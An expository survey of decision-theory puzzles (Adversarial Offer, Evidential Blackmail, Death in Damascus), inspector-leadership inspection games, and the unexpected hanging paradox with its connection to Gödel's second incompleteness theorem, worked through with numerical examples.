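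Suspecting that he is the seller's simulation would not help the buyer either, although Neal thinks this suspicion makes one-boxing right for a follower of CDT when the predictor simulates people. Suppose the buyer thinks he is equally likely to be real or simulated, cares only about what the real buyer gets, and expects his counterpart to decline. If he is real, the simulation has declined, so both boxes are full and buying one gains him $2. If he is the simulation, the real buyer declines and gains nothing, whatever the simulation does. He therefore expects buying to gain 0.5 × $2 = $1, so he would buy even if he had planned to decline.

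A coin that the seller couldn't predict would help the buyer more. If he always bought a box but let the coin decide which, he would find $3 half the time and gain $0.50 on average. CDT gives him no reason to prefer the coin, though. Under CDT, tossing it is worse than taking the box that looks better, or just as good if the two look equally good. A CDT buyer might settle such a tie alphabetically. The seller could also add a cent to the first box to make a tie less likely.

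The seller can deter the buyer from tossing a coin by watching him and removing the money from the boxes if she sees him toss one. Tossing the coin would then cause him to lose money, so CDT tells him not to. He chooses without the coin and buys a box for the original reason. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a seller who can detect a coin toss, or even a silent counting rhyme, no less realistic than one who can predict a choice. The seller would do less well to leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss, as Nozick's predictor does, because a buyer who knew this and thought she expected him to toss a coin would believe both boxes were empty and keep his dollar.

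### Ratificationism and staying undecided

Some causal decision theorists also accept *ratificationism*, the view that an agent should make only ratifiable choices. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best, by CDT's standard, once the agent knows they will make it. Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable choice in Newcomb's problem.

In Adversarial Offer, a buyer who can't use a coin has no ratifiable choice. If he knows that he will buy the first box, there is at least a 75% chance that the second contains $3, so he would rather buy that one, and vice versa. If he knows that he will buy nothing, each box has at least a 75% chance of being full, so he would rather buy either. Choosing each box half the time with an unpredictable coin is ratifiable, unless the seller leaves the boxes empty when she predicts a toss. When no choice is ratifiable, ratificationism rules out the losing purchase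 but doesn't identify an alternative.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, defends CDT in a similar way. He thinks that an option must maximise expected utility by the beliefs one has at the moment of choice, not just by those one had before deliberating. According to Schwarz, the buyer then can't rationally choose either box or choose to decline, and should remain undecided. If the predictor can't foresee how the indecision will resolve, the buyer gets a full box about half the time and gains $0.50 on average, just as he would with the coin. He then has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday, and he does better than a follower of EDT, who gains nothing.

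This changes the case, however, because the seller was supposed to be right 75% of the time. Schwarz considers what happens if the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision ends. Being undecided is then worth −$0.25 on average, while each box looks worth $0.50 after subtracting its price. So indecision is unstable too, and the problem has no rational solution in his sense. Schwarz suggests that buying nothing is still intuitively better than buying a box, which would remove the difficulty. He also understands the view that no option in such a case is rationally right or wrong. Someone who knew he was inclined to buy a box anyway could then sensibly pay the $0.20 to protect himself from his own foolishness.

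Schwarz sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is right, and few people would disagree. But he prefers to decline because of an intuition about the case, not because of CDT. Under CDT, declining is as unstable as buying. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT", and Schwarz avoids it by departing from what they mean by orthodox.

He is more troubled by a case from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. A woman takes one of three boxes, A, B and C, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next in order, with A following C. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box it predicted she would end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a debt of $100 in the one before it. Suppose she takes A. If she swaps it for B, A probably contained the debt and B is probably empty, so swapping left her $40 better off. If she keeps A, it is probably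 empty and B probably contains $100, so swapping would have left her $40 better off. A follower of CDT therefore swaps, and usually ends up with an empty box and $60 less. A follower of EDT keeps her box and loses nothing.

Schwarz accepts that the woman should swap. He compares her to a two-boxer, because the predictor has put a debt in the first box of people who will swap and nothing in the first box of people who won't. This seems right. Adversarial Offer is different because the buyer could have declined at no cost whatever the seller had predicted, whereas keeping her box would have cost the woman $100, given what the predictor had already done.

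### Evidential Blackmail

Followers of EDT turn down the seller's boxes, but a predictor can take money from them in another way, which Soares and Fallenstein describe in a case called Evidential Blackmail. A stock-trading agent has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that will force him to resign and cost it $150 million. An honest researcher has found out whether there is a scandal. The researcher also has the agent's source code and can predict perfectly whether it would pay him $100 million if he sent it a certain message.

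He sends the message only if there is no scandal and he predicts that the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that the agent won't. In the message, he explains this rule, says that one of the two situations has occurred without revealing which, and asks for $100 million.

An EDT agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. A CDT agent refuses, because the scandal has already either happened or not and paying can't change that. An FDT agent also refuses, because its decision affects in which cases the message arrives but not whether there is a scandal.

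| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent would pay | Gets the message and pays $100 million | Gets no message and loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Agent would refuse | Gets no message and loses nothing | Gets the message and loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

The payer loses an average of 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. The refuser loses an average of only the second term, $0.6 million, which the payer cannot avoid either.

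The researcher creates the link between refusing and a scandal by choosing whom to write to. If scandals affect four of 1,000 agents that would pay and four of 1,000 that would refuse, he writes to the 996 payers without a scandal and the four refusers with one. Among the agents that hear from him, no payer faces a scandal, but every refuser does, although scandals were equally common in the two groups. An EDT agent takes this pattern as a reason to pay, because it considers only what is likely given the message and the act.

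Another version is known as XOR Blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two". In the entry *termite dilemma*, an honest predictor writes to the owner of an apartment building that exactly one of two things is true: he will pay her $1,000, or his building already has a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000 to control. According to the entry, the name is a poor fit because this isn't blackmail in the usual sense. The predictor didn't put the termites there and isn't threatening to do anything. She still exploits the owner, because she profits from foreseeing that he will pay for the good news that his building has no termites.

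The scheme is usually less powerful than it looks with a perfect predictor. Suppose the stock-trading agent's researcher is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is a scandal. If the agent receives the message and refuses, either the researcher foresaw the refusal and there is a scandal, which has a probability of 0.004 × 0.99 = 0.00396, or he wrongly expected payment and there is no scandal, which has a probability of 0.996 × 0.01 = 0.00996. The chance of a scandal is then about 28%, so the agent expects to lose $42.7 million by refusing. This is less than the $100 million it would have to pay, so an agent that follows EDT will refuse.

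To collect the full amount, the researcher would have to be right about 99.8% of the time, because scandals are so rare that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than true ones. If he is less accurate, he can ask for less. An EDT agent would pay almost $42.7 million at 99% accuracy and about $5.2 million at 90%. As with the seller's boxes, he can make money at any accuracy above one half.

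### Defences of evidential decision theory

Among agents that receive the message, those that pay lose $100 million and those that refuse lose $150 million, so one could defend paying by comparing only these agents. Followers of EDT argue in the same way when they point out that one-boxers leave richer than two-boxers. But the researcher decided which agents would be in this comparison. Among all agents that might have received the message, payers lose $99.6 million more on average than refusers. A follower of EDT could insist that only the recipients matter, because the agent knows that it is one of them, but she would then have trouble appealing to the general success of people who follow her theory.

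The philosopher Ellery Eells based a different defence on self-knowledge. He thought that a predictor's forecast and an agent's choice both come from the agent's beliefs and desires, which she can notice before acting, as she would notice a tickle. Once she knows her inclination, her act gives her no further evidence about the forecast. Eells concluded that a follower of EDT would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Soares and Fallenstein say this defence doesn't apply to Evidential Blackmail. A perfect predictor's forecast always matches what the agent finally does, so an agent who noticed an inclination to pay would still have to treat refusing as a sign of a scandal.

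Other philosophers have tried to let the agent reconsider after learning what it has decided. An agent that has decided to pay can conclude that there is no scandal. It would save $100 million if it could then refuse without the researcher having foreseen the refusal, but it gains nothing if the researcher also foresees changes of mind. Soares and Fallenstein consider such repairs largely unsuccessful so far.

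An agent's prior certainty about its own choice can also protect it, though only by accident. EDT evaluates an act by supposing that the agent performs it, and this evaluation is undefined if the agent gives the act a probability of zero. An agent that is certain it will refuse therefore never considers paying, but certainty that it will pay would rule out refusing in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with observing that sufficiently extreme beliefs can make a follower of EDT do anything.

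A defender of EDT could also blame the strange predictor rather than EDT. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) answers this defence with a case that needs no such predictor. The title refers to Lewis's charge that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational" because it recommends acts for the news they bring. Isaacs and Levinstein don't think Newcomb's problem supports this charge, since FDT also recommends taking one box, but not for the sake of good news. They think XOR Blackmail supports the charge better, and their own case better still.

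In that case, captors toss a coin and will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails. They then show him a light in each of two rounds. The light has a 90% chance of being red if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads, and otherwise it is green. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. The captors erase his memory between rounds, so he never knows which round he is in, but he is certain that he decides the same way each time he sees red.

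John now sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, he should give himself a 90% chance of being tortured. If he is someone who pays, he may have rigged the light himself, so it is weaker evidence of torture, and the chance falls to about 87%. (Isaacs and Levinstein calculate this for a version in which one light is bright and the other dim, to avoid a dispute about how to reason when two experiences are exactly alike.) If John cares much more about torture than about a dollar, EDT tells him to pay. Yet the captors torture people who pay exactly as often as people who don't. Paying only makes him more likely to see red when he is safe.

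So EDT loses by the usual argument from results. Isaacs and Levinstein think that Eells's defence fails too, because the connection depends on what John actually does and not on any inclination he might notice. They accept that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly stop him from paying, but they distrust such requirements because these sometimes forbid every option, as in Adversarial Offer. Ahmed, who defends EDT, prefers to reserve the ostrich charge for theories that recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that EDT doesn't recommend the pill, but reply that paying the dollar is a mistake whatever one calls it.

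A follower of EDT could also move to choosing policies. Before any message arrives, EDT ranks refusing above paying, because the expected loss is $0.6 million for an agent that expects to refuse and $100.2 million for one that expects to pay. An EDT agent that expected to give in would therefore spend up to $99.6 million on a device that stopped it from paying the researcher. Like the buyer on Monday, it would accept a certain loss to prevent its own later choice, when it could refuse without buying anything. EDT's defenders can at least say that the message will change what the agent knows, whereas the buyer learns nothing between Monday and Tuesday.

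## Random choice and inspections that find nothing

The seller in Adversarial Offer can foresee that a buyer will toss a coin, but not how the coin will land. He will make money from her unless she can punish him for tossing it. Matching pennies is the simplest game in which a random draw protects someone from a forecaster.

### Matching pennies

Two players, a hider and a guesser, each put down a penny at the same moment, showing heads or tails. The guesser wins $1 from the hider if the pennies match and pays her $1 if they don't. If he learns that she shows heads 60% of the time, he can play heads in every round and gain an average of 20 cents a round. In general, if she shows heads with probability *p*, a guesser who knows this can win a share of the rounds equal to the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is smallest when *p* is ½.

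If she tosses her penny fairly, he wins half the rounds on average, however he plays. When he guesses heads with probability *g*, he matches her with probability ½ × *g* + ½ × (1 − *g*), which is always ½. As in rock-paper-scissors, learning her odds doesn't help him, because he would need to know the result of each toss. A computer program that takes its "random" numbers from a fixed formula isn't protected in this way against someone who knows the formula and the starting number.

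A fair toss is best here only because the stakes are equal. Suppose the guesser wins $3 when both pennies show heads and $1 when both show tails, and pays $2 when they differ. Against a fair toss, he can play heads every time and gain an average of 50 cents a round. If the hider shows heads only three times in eight, he loses an average of 12.5 cents a round whether he plays heads or tails. Because both choices give him the same average result, he gains nothing by knowing her odds.

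### Death in Damascus

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the puzzle Death in Damascus in 1978. It resembles matching pennies against a guesser who has already put down his coin. Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." Death's appointment book lists either Damascus or Aleppo, and the man will die if he is in that city. He can't change the entry, which Death based on an extremely reliable prediction of where he would be.

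Soares and Levinstein (2017) give a numerical version of the case in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. The man values his life at $1,000, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1, and for simplicity Death is never wrong. If the man is 90% sure that he will stay, he is also 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT, staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899. But as he comes to favour fleeing, he has more reason to think that Death will be in Aleppo, which makes staying look better. The two options are equally good only when he is 50.05% sure that he will stay.

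Causal decision theorists disagree about what he should do at that point. According to Soares and Levinstein, James Joyce allows him to choose either city, while Frank Arntzenius thinks that CDT settles only what he should believe about his choice. On either view, if Death can foresee how he will break the tie, he dies whichever city he chooses, and going to Aleppo also costs him a dollar.

### Paying for a coin

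Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) adds a merchant to the story. For a small fee, the merchant will toss a coin to decide where the man goes. Death can foresee whether the man will accept this offer but not how the coin will land.

Suppose the fee is $1 and travel is now free. Let *p* be the man's probability that Death is in Damascus. Under CDT, going to Aleppo is worth $1,000 × *p* and staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − *p*). These values add up to $1,000, so at least one is $500 or more. Whatever *p* is, the coin sends him to the city where Death is half the time, so using the coin is worth $500 less the fee, or $499. A follower of CDT therefore never pays for the coin. The same arithmetic leads the buyer in Adversarial Offer to pay for a box.

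But people who decline the coin die, and half of those who buy it live. Ahmed thinks buying the coin is clearly right and that CDT must be false because it never recommends buying it. EDT recommends the coin because buying it is evidence that the man is more likely to survive. FDT recommends it because Death's forecast depends on the man's decision procedure, which doesn't determine how the coin lands.

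The coin can be worth paying for even if Death's predictions are imperfect. If Death correctly predicts which city a man will choose with probability *a*, a man who chooses for himself survives with probability 1 − *a*. The coin is then worth any fee below $1,000 × *a* − $500, which is $400 at 90% accuracy and $10 at 51%. A $1 fee is worth paying if Death is right more than 50.1% of the time.

### How defenders of CDT answer

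Harper thought that a person who is evenly balanced between two cities has already "reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". If Death can't foresee which city he will choose, the man gets an even chance of survival for free and would be foolish to pay for the merchant's coin. Lu adds in *On Dicing with Death* that the man could toss the penny he was going to give the merchant. This is a good reply whenever the man can randomize for free, but Ahmed stipulates that Death can foresee everything except the merchant's coin.

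Lu doubts that Death could have such an odd combination of powers. If Death extrapolates from the man's past behaviour, he has no earlier meetings of this kind to learn from. If Death simulates the man's deliberation, the simulation will end evenly balanced between the cities, as the man does, so Death still won't know where the man will go. But the second argument assumes that a random event breaks the tie. If habit breaks it, or the man is a deterministic program, a full simulation will break it in the same way. Death also doesn't need extraordinary powers, since 51% accuracy is enough.

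Schwarz replied to Ahmed in a blog post with the same title, *Dicing with death*. He points out that the result depends on which of two things Death can foresee: the coin toss, or whatever finally moves an undecided person. The average payoffs, converted to the sums used here, are as follows if CDT recommends staying undecided:

| Death can foresee | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
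| Neither | $500 | $499 |
| Only the coin toss | $500 | $0 |
| Only how indecision ends | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

EDT does worse in the first two cases and better only in the third, the one Ahmed chose. Schwarz argues that even there CDT does not recommend indecision, since a man who knows that staying undecided means certain death will think any of his options better. But if he becomes sure he will use the coin, going straight to a city looks slightly better, because it saves the fee. No choice is stable, as in Schwarz's treatment of Adversarial Offer, but here he suggests a way to rank unstable options, and the coin ranks first.

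To make the instability more intuitive, Schwarz imagines that the man loses his arms if he uses the coin. If he were confident that he would use it, he would then think that he could go straight to Aleppo instead, with the same chance of survival, and keep his arms. But Death would have foreseen this change of mind. The man can expect an even chance in Aleppo only if he treats Death's forecast as fixed while he revises his own plan, and Ahmed objects to treating it that way.

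Lu also compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of the shots he faces. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of her shot but leaves a small scar on her hand. In the first case, the goalkeeper watches her muscles and face until she kicks, so using the gadget causes him to lose his advantage, and CDT recommends it. In the second, he makes his prediction when she steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks she shouldn't use the gadget in the second case because he has already decided, and that people who would buy Ahmed's coin are confusing the two cases. But if he really does save 99% of shots with his eyes closed, a kicker who uses the gadget will score half the time and one who doesn't will score once in a hundred, so anyone who would buy the coin can give the same reason for using the gadget.

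Lu accepts that followers of CDT will do badly if the case is possible and they have no free way to randomise, but replies that rationality requires only making the best of one's situation. This reply, like Lewis's defence of two-boxers, fits Newcomb's problem better than it fits this case, because here the coin gives the man an even chance of living whatever Death has written.

Soares and Levinstein concede that some other version of CDT might buy the coin, so they offer another case, Death on Olympus. The man can also climb Mount Olympus, which is worth $500 to him if Death meets him there and −$1 if not. Aleppo and Damascus are both better than Olympus wherever Death is, so no standard version of CDT recommends the climb. A climber dies $500 better off than CDT's followers, who die with nothing. But someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem has already accepted this kind of loss,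 so the coin is probably the more awkward case for CDT.

The disagreement disappears if the man can buy the coin before Death fills in his book. Buying it would then affect how often Death finds him, so CDT would recommend it. Inspectors can often act first in the same way, by announcing the odds of an inspection before anyone decides whether to break the rules.

### Inspecting without a commitment

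An inspector decides each day whether to visit a factory, and its owner decides whether to dump waste illegally. The owner gains 1 from a violation the inspector misses and loses 4 from one she catches. The inspector loses 1 when she visits and finds nothing, 3 when she catches a violation and 10 when she misses one. She would rather have no violation than catch one, because the waste does some harm before she finds it.

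| | Owner complies | Owner violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | Inspector loses 1, owner gets 0 | Inspector loses 3, owner loses 4 |
| Inspector stays away | Nobody gains or loses | Inspector loses 10, owner gains 1 |

If the owner expects a visit, he complies. If the inspector expects him to comply, she stays away. But if he expects her to stay away, he violates, and then she would rather visit. Whatever definite choices they make, one of them would do better by switching, so both have to be unpredictable, as in matching pennies.

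If she visits with probability *i*, a violation is worth (1 − *i*) − 4*i* = 1 − 5*i* to the owner on average. This is zero when *i* is 1/5, so at that rate he does equally well by violating or complying. If he violates with probability *v*, she loses (1 − *v*) + 3*v* = 1 + 2*v* on average by visiting and 10*v* by staying away. These are equal, at 1.25, when *v* is 1/8. Over 100 days at these rates, she can expect to catch 2.5 violations, miss 10, and make 17.5 visits that find nothing.

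A heavier fine doesn't reduce the inspector's daily loss here. If the owner lost 9 when caught, she would need to visit only one day in ten, half as often as before, to make him indifferent between complying and violating. But he would still violate one day in eight, because that rate depends only on her costs, and she would still lose 1.25 a day.

### Announcing the odds

Now suppose the inspector can commit to inspecting at random and the owner knows the odds. If she inspects with 21% probability each day, he would lose 0.05 on average by violating, so he complies every day. She loses 0.21 a day instead of 1.25.

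| Announced chance of a visit | Owner's average gain from violating | What he does | Inspector's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | Violates | 10 |
| 19% | 0.05 | Violates | 8.67 |
| 21% | −0.05 | Complies | 0.21 |
| 30% | −0.50 | Complies | 0.30 |
| 100% | −4 | Complies | 1 |

An inspector who sets the chance of a visit slightly too low loses far more than one who sets it slightly too high, so she should leave a margin if she is unsure what the owner stands to gain. If he actually gains 1.5 from an undetected violation, he will violate unless the chance of a visit is above 27.3%. Announcing 30% instead of 21% would deter him and cost her only 0.09 more a day.

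The idea goes back to Maschler's *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (1966). Maschler assumed that the inspector can announce her odds but that the other party, having promised to comply, can't openly threaten to break his word. This assumption matters because if the owner could bind himself to violating on 12% of days, the inspector would lose 1.20 a day by staying away and 1.24 by visiting, so she would stay away and he would violate without ever being caught.

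Game theorists call this arrangement inspector leadership. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, survey a literature that began with arms control in the 1960s and conclude that leadership applies naturally to such games. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves that in games of this form the leader does best to commit to the same odds she would have used without a commitment, here one in five. The other party is then indifferent, but in equilibrium he complies, because otherwise she could raise the odds slightly and make complying strictly better for him. He averages zero with or without her commitment, while her loss falls from 1.25 to 0.2.

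In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) allow for false alarms and still find that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party complies when the inspector announces her procedures. But false alarms penalise compliance, so she has to inspect more often to deter violations. If she wrongly finds a violation on one in ten visits to a compliant factory, and the owner loses 4 each time, she has to visit more than 21.7% of the time, so the announced 21% no longer deters him.

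### What tempts the inspector to skip a visit

With a 21% chance of a visit each day, the inspector can expect to make 21 visits in 100 days. She knows before each one that she will find nothing, because the owner has already decided to comply. Visiting costs her 1 and staying at home costs nothing. If nobody will learn that she skipped the visit, or if this is her last day dealing with the owner, CDT recommends staying at home.

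If the owner foresees that she will reason this way every time, the announcement has no effect. He won't expect any visits, so he will violate. She can foresee this and will want to visit after all, because she loses 3 if she catches a violation and 10 if she misses one. They are then back in the game without a commitment, in which she loses 1.25 a day. The policy would have reduced that loss by 1.04, but she gives it up by keeping the freedom to save 0.21 a day.

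Even occasional skipping is dangerous if the owner can predict how often the inspector does it. If she announces odds of 21% but skips more than one scheduled visit in 21, the real chance of a visit falls below one in five and he will violate. With announced odds of 25%, she could skip almost one scheduled visit in five before he started to violate. The owner can also defeat the policy by learning the result of the draw. If someone in her office tells him each morning whether she is coming, he will violate on the 79% of days when she isn't, and she will lose 8.11 a day.

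Like the hitchhiker who pays the driver, the inspector bears the local cost of her policy even when it works perfectly, since she makes a fruitless visit about one day in five. Her record doesn't show whether these visits deter the owner, because it would be the same if the owner would never have violated anyway. A manager who judged her by the violations she caught would conclude that she was wasting her time, even if the visits were working. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter in a book on verification, notes that in practice inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases, and examines which inspection strategies deter violations.

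The case for making the visit is stronger than the case for refusing a single blackmailer, because the visit passes Gauthier's revised test even when that day is considered alone. The inspector loses 1 on a day when her visit finds nothing, but without her commitment she would have expected to lose 1.25. Parfit and Schwarz could still say that announcing the odds was rational but making the visit is irrational.

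The inspector can let a device decide instead of relying on her own resolve. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel" that decides with a verifiable probability whether to inspect. This commitment is harder to check than a contract never to pay a blackmailer. A single payment proves a breach of the contract, but a day without a visit is consistent with a fair wheel, so the owner has to be able to examine the wheel as well as the visits.

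### A fixed number of inspections

Some inspectors have a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period. Von Stengel analyses this problem for an inspected party who sees each visit when it happens and knows how many are left. Suppose the inspector can make one visit in three days, the owner intends at most one violation, and the owner's gain and loss are still 1 and 4.

If she is equally likely to come on each day, he can wait for her visit and then violate safely. This works unless she comes on the last day, so a violation occurs two thirds of the time. By von Stengel's formula, she should come on the last day with probability 5/7 and on each of the other two days with probability 1/7. The owner then gains 2/7 on average whether he violates on the first day or waits for her visit. If she has committed to these probabilities, in equilibrium he waits, and a violation occurs only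 two sevenths of the time.

If the first two days pass without a visit, the inspector and the owner both know that she will come on the third. The owner therefore complies, and she finds nothing. But if she ruled out the third day because he would expect her, he could always violate safely then. A teacher who wants to give a surprise exam has a similar reason to keep the last day possible.

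## Why the prisoner's argument in the unexpected hanging fails

Students who hear that a surprise exam is coming may argue by backward induction that the teacher can't hold one. Most people learn this argument from the story of the unexpected hanging.

On Sunday, a judge tells a prisoner that he will hang at noon on one of the next five days, and that he won't know which day until the hangman knocks on his door. The prisoner reasons that no day fits this description and concludes that he is safe. The hangman knocks on Wednesday. The prisoner is surprised, so everything the judge told him has come true.

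The prisoner's reasoning has six steps:

1. If he is alive on Thursday evening, only Friday will be left. This assumes that he will hang at some point that week.
2. On Thursday evening he would therefore know that he will hang on Friday. This assumes that he would still know the judge's announcement to be true.
3. A hanging on Friday wouldn't surprise him, so it won't happen. This assumes that the judge will keep his promise of a surprise.
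4. If he is alive on Wednesday evening, he will know that Friday is out and only Thursday is left, so a hanging on Thursday wouldn't surprise him either. This assumes that he would know on Wednesday everything he has just worked out, including what he would know on Thursday.
5. The same reasoning removes Wednesday, Tuesday and Monday. For each earlier day, he needs one more assumption about what he will know on one evening about his knowledge on the next.
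6. No day is left, so he will not hang. This assumes that he can rely on a conclusion that contradicts the assumption he started from.

Step 6 is wrong whether or not the other steps are right, as Dietzfelbinger (2026) points out in *Dismantling the Surprise Test “Paradox”*. The prisoner began by assuming that he would hang that week. If he then concludes that he won't, he has shown only that his assumptions can't all be true. That gives him no reason to reject the assumption that he will hang rather than one of the others.

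### Origins and the one-day version

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* traces this kind of elimination argument to German folktales of 1756. The modern puzzle dates from the 1940s. According to *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox* (Chow, 1998), its earliest version was probably Lennart Ekbom's surprise drill.

In the first published response, in 1948, the philosopher D. J. O'Connor sided with the prisoner. He compared the announcement to the remark "I am not speaking now", which is consistent but can't be true when anyone says it aloud. On this view, a teacher who wants to surprise her class should say nothing beforehand. But an announcement spoils only part of the surprise, because the students learn that there will be an exam but not when. In 1951, Michael Scriven pointed out that the exam does surprise the students, despite the argument.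 W. V. O. Quine argued in 1953 that the prisoner's mistake is in the first step of his argument.

Gardner popularized the puzzle in his *Scientific American* column. By 1998, philosophers and mathematicians had published nearly a hundred papers on it without agreeing on a solution. Chow thinks most of these papers had solved it, but for different versions of the argument. The word "surprise" is vague enough to allow several reasonable versions, and he sees no need to choose a single correct one.

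We can test a proposed solution by shortening the week to a single day. The judge now tells the prisoner, "You will hang tomorrow, and you won't expect it." If the prisoner expects to hang, the judge was wrong to say he wouldn't, so he may wonder whether he will hang at all. If he then decides that he is safe, the hangman can come and prove the judge right. This version has no chain of days, so a solution that blames only the step from ruling out Friday to ruling out Thursday can't explain it.

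### Surprise as a day that nobody can deduce

The hanging can surprise the prisoner only if he can't deduce its date the evening before. Chow asks which premises the prisoner may use in this deduction. If he may use none, his argument can't begin. If he may use only the fact that he will hang that week, he can rule out Friday but no other day. On Wednesday evening, that fact leaves both Thursday and Friday open, and he could exclude Friday only by using the promise of a surprise.

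He therefore has to use the whole announcement, including that promise. The announcement amounts to "You will hang this week, and you won't be able to deduce the day from this announcement", so it refers to itself. In 1958, R. Shaw blamed the paradox on this self-reference. But mathematicians can make some self-referential statements precise. The logician Kurt Gödel had shown how to give every sentence of arithmetic a code number, which allows a sentence to refer to its own provability.

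In 1964, Frederic Fitch used Gödel's technique to write out the announcement for a two-day week. Call it S. It states that exactly one of two things is true:

- The prisoner will hang on Monday, and nobody can deduce this from S.
- The prisoner will hang on Tuesday, and nobody can deduce this from S together with the fact that he did not hang on Monday.

Suppose that S is true and the prisoner does not hang on Monday. Then he must hang on Tuesday. But the statement about Tuesday rules out this kind of deduction, so that statement is false. If S is true, he must therefore hang on Monday. This too is a deduction from S, so the statement about Monday is also false. S therefore contradicts itself, whatever the judge does.

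The one-day version also contradicts itself, in fewer steps. The judge says, "You will hang tomorrow, and nobody can deduce this from what I am telling you," but anyone can deduce the hanging from the first clause.

Fitch's result seems to imply that the judge was at fault, even though the judge's announcement came true. Chow replies that the result concerns the prisoner's interpretation of the announcement. The prisoner's argument requires Fitch's reading, but the judge probably didn't mean it that way. The announcement came true in the sense that the hangman psychologically surprised the prisoner on Wednesday, and the elimination argument doesn't work on a promise of that kind.

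Another objection is that the announcement itself must matter, because there would have been no paradox if the judge had chosen the day in secret. Chow answers that the act of announcing is already part of what the judge means. He is promising a surprise even though he is now telling the prisoner about it. This answers the objection but leaves open what a prisoner who understood the judge correctly could have known.

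### The link to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

A contradictory announcement is also a poor basis for knowledge, because anything follows from a contradiction. On Tuesday evening, the prisoner can deduce that he will hang on Wednesday, but he can equally well deduce that he will hang on Thursday. Kritchman and Raz (2010), in *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, therefore propose a stricter definition, under which the prisoner knows the day only if he can prove that he will hang on that day and cannot prove that he will hang on any other.

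With this definition, the prisoner can conclude only that *if* the announcement is consistent, he won't hang on Friday. On Thursday evening he could prove that he will hang on Friday, but this would count as knowledge only if the announcement is consistent, since otherwise he could prove the same of every other day. To rule out Thursday in the same way, he would have to prove that the announcement is consistent.

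The prisoner can't prove that the announcement is consistent with ordinary mathematics. Together, the two form a theory that includes basic arithmetic, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that no consistent theory of this kind contains a proof of its own consistency. Kritchman and Raz conclude that the judge can't surprise a prisoner on Friday if the prisoner believes the theory is consistent, but can surprise him on any other day.

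This stops the argument only because surprise is defined by what the prisoner can prove. On Wednesday evening, a prisoner who is sure the theory is consistent can still infer that he won't hang on Friday and so must hang on Thursday. He will correctly expect the Thursday hanging, but it will still count as a surprise because he could not prove its date. This treatment of Friday also seems to make the one-day announcement impossible to fulfil for such a prisoner, since its only day is the last one.

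Kritchman and Raz also use an argument like the prisoner's to give a new proof of Gödel's theorem. They define the complexity of a whole number as the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Gregory Chaitin had shown that every consistent theory with enough arithmetic has some limit *L* such that no proof within it can show that any particular number has a complexity above *L*. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs and print the number from the first such proof it found. That number would then have a short program, so the proof's conclusion would be false.

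There are more numbers from 0 to 2^(*L*+1) than there are programs of length *L* or less, so at least one of these numbers has a complexity above *L*. If *m* is the count of such numbers, the case *m* = 1 corresponds to Friday. In that case, a mathematician could run the short programs that output all the other numbers and prove by elimination that the remaining one was the complex one. Chaitin's result rules out such a proof if the theory is consistent.

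Suppose that someone could prove the theory's consistency within the theory. She could then prove that *m* is at least 2. The same reasoning would rule out 2, then 3, and so on, until *m* was larger than the whole collection of numbers, which is impossible. Every step of the elimination is valid, so if the theory is consistent, she cannot prove its consistency within it. Kritchman and Raz suspect that the prisoner's argument also relies on the unstated assumption that such a proof is possible.

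### What the prisoner knows on the last evening

Other philosophers define surprise by what the prisoner knows, whether or not he can prove it. Quine observed that the prisoner has refuted only the assumption that he knows the announcement is true, so the announcement itself may still be true. A prisoner who understands this will admit on Thursday evening that he may hang on Friday or not at all. If he is then hanged on Friday, he will not have known it beforehand.

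Quine's diagnosis also applies when the announcement covers only one day. If the prisoner knew that the announcement was true, he would know both that he will hang tomorrow and that he doesn't know he will. Nobody can know both, because whatever a person knows is true. The prisoner therefore can't know that the announcement is true, so the judge can keep his word.

Paul Weiss had reached a similar conclusion in 1952 by denying that statements about a free choice are true or false before someone makes it. Quine thought this gave up too much logic. Quine's view also has a problem, because people usually learn something from such announcements. A class that hears about a surprise exam starts revising, and it would be odd to say that the students don't know an exam is coming.

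Chow sets out the conflict for a two-day week, using three principles:

- Someone who knows several things also knows what follows from them.
- Everyone knows the truths of logic.
- Nobody knows anything false.

These principles are inconsistent with the assumption that the prisoner knows on the first evening that he will still know the announcement on the second. Chow thinks it is enough to show the prisoner this inconsistency, without deciding which assumption is false. He reports that the assumption people most often reject is that the prisoner knows the announcement at all.

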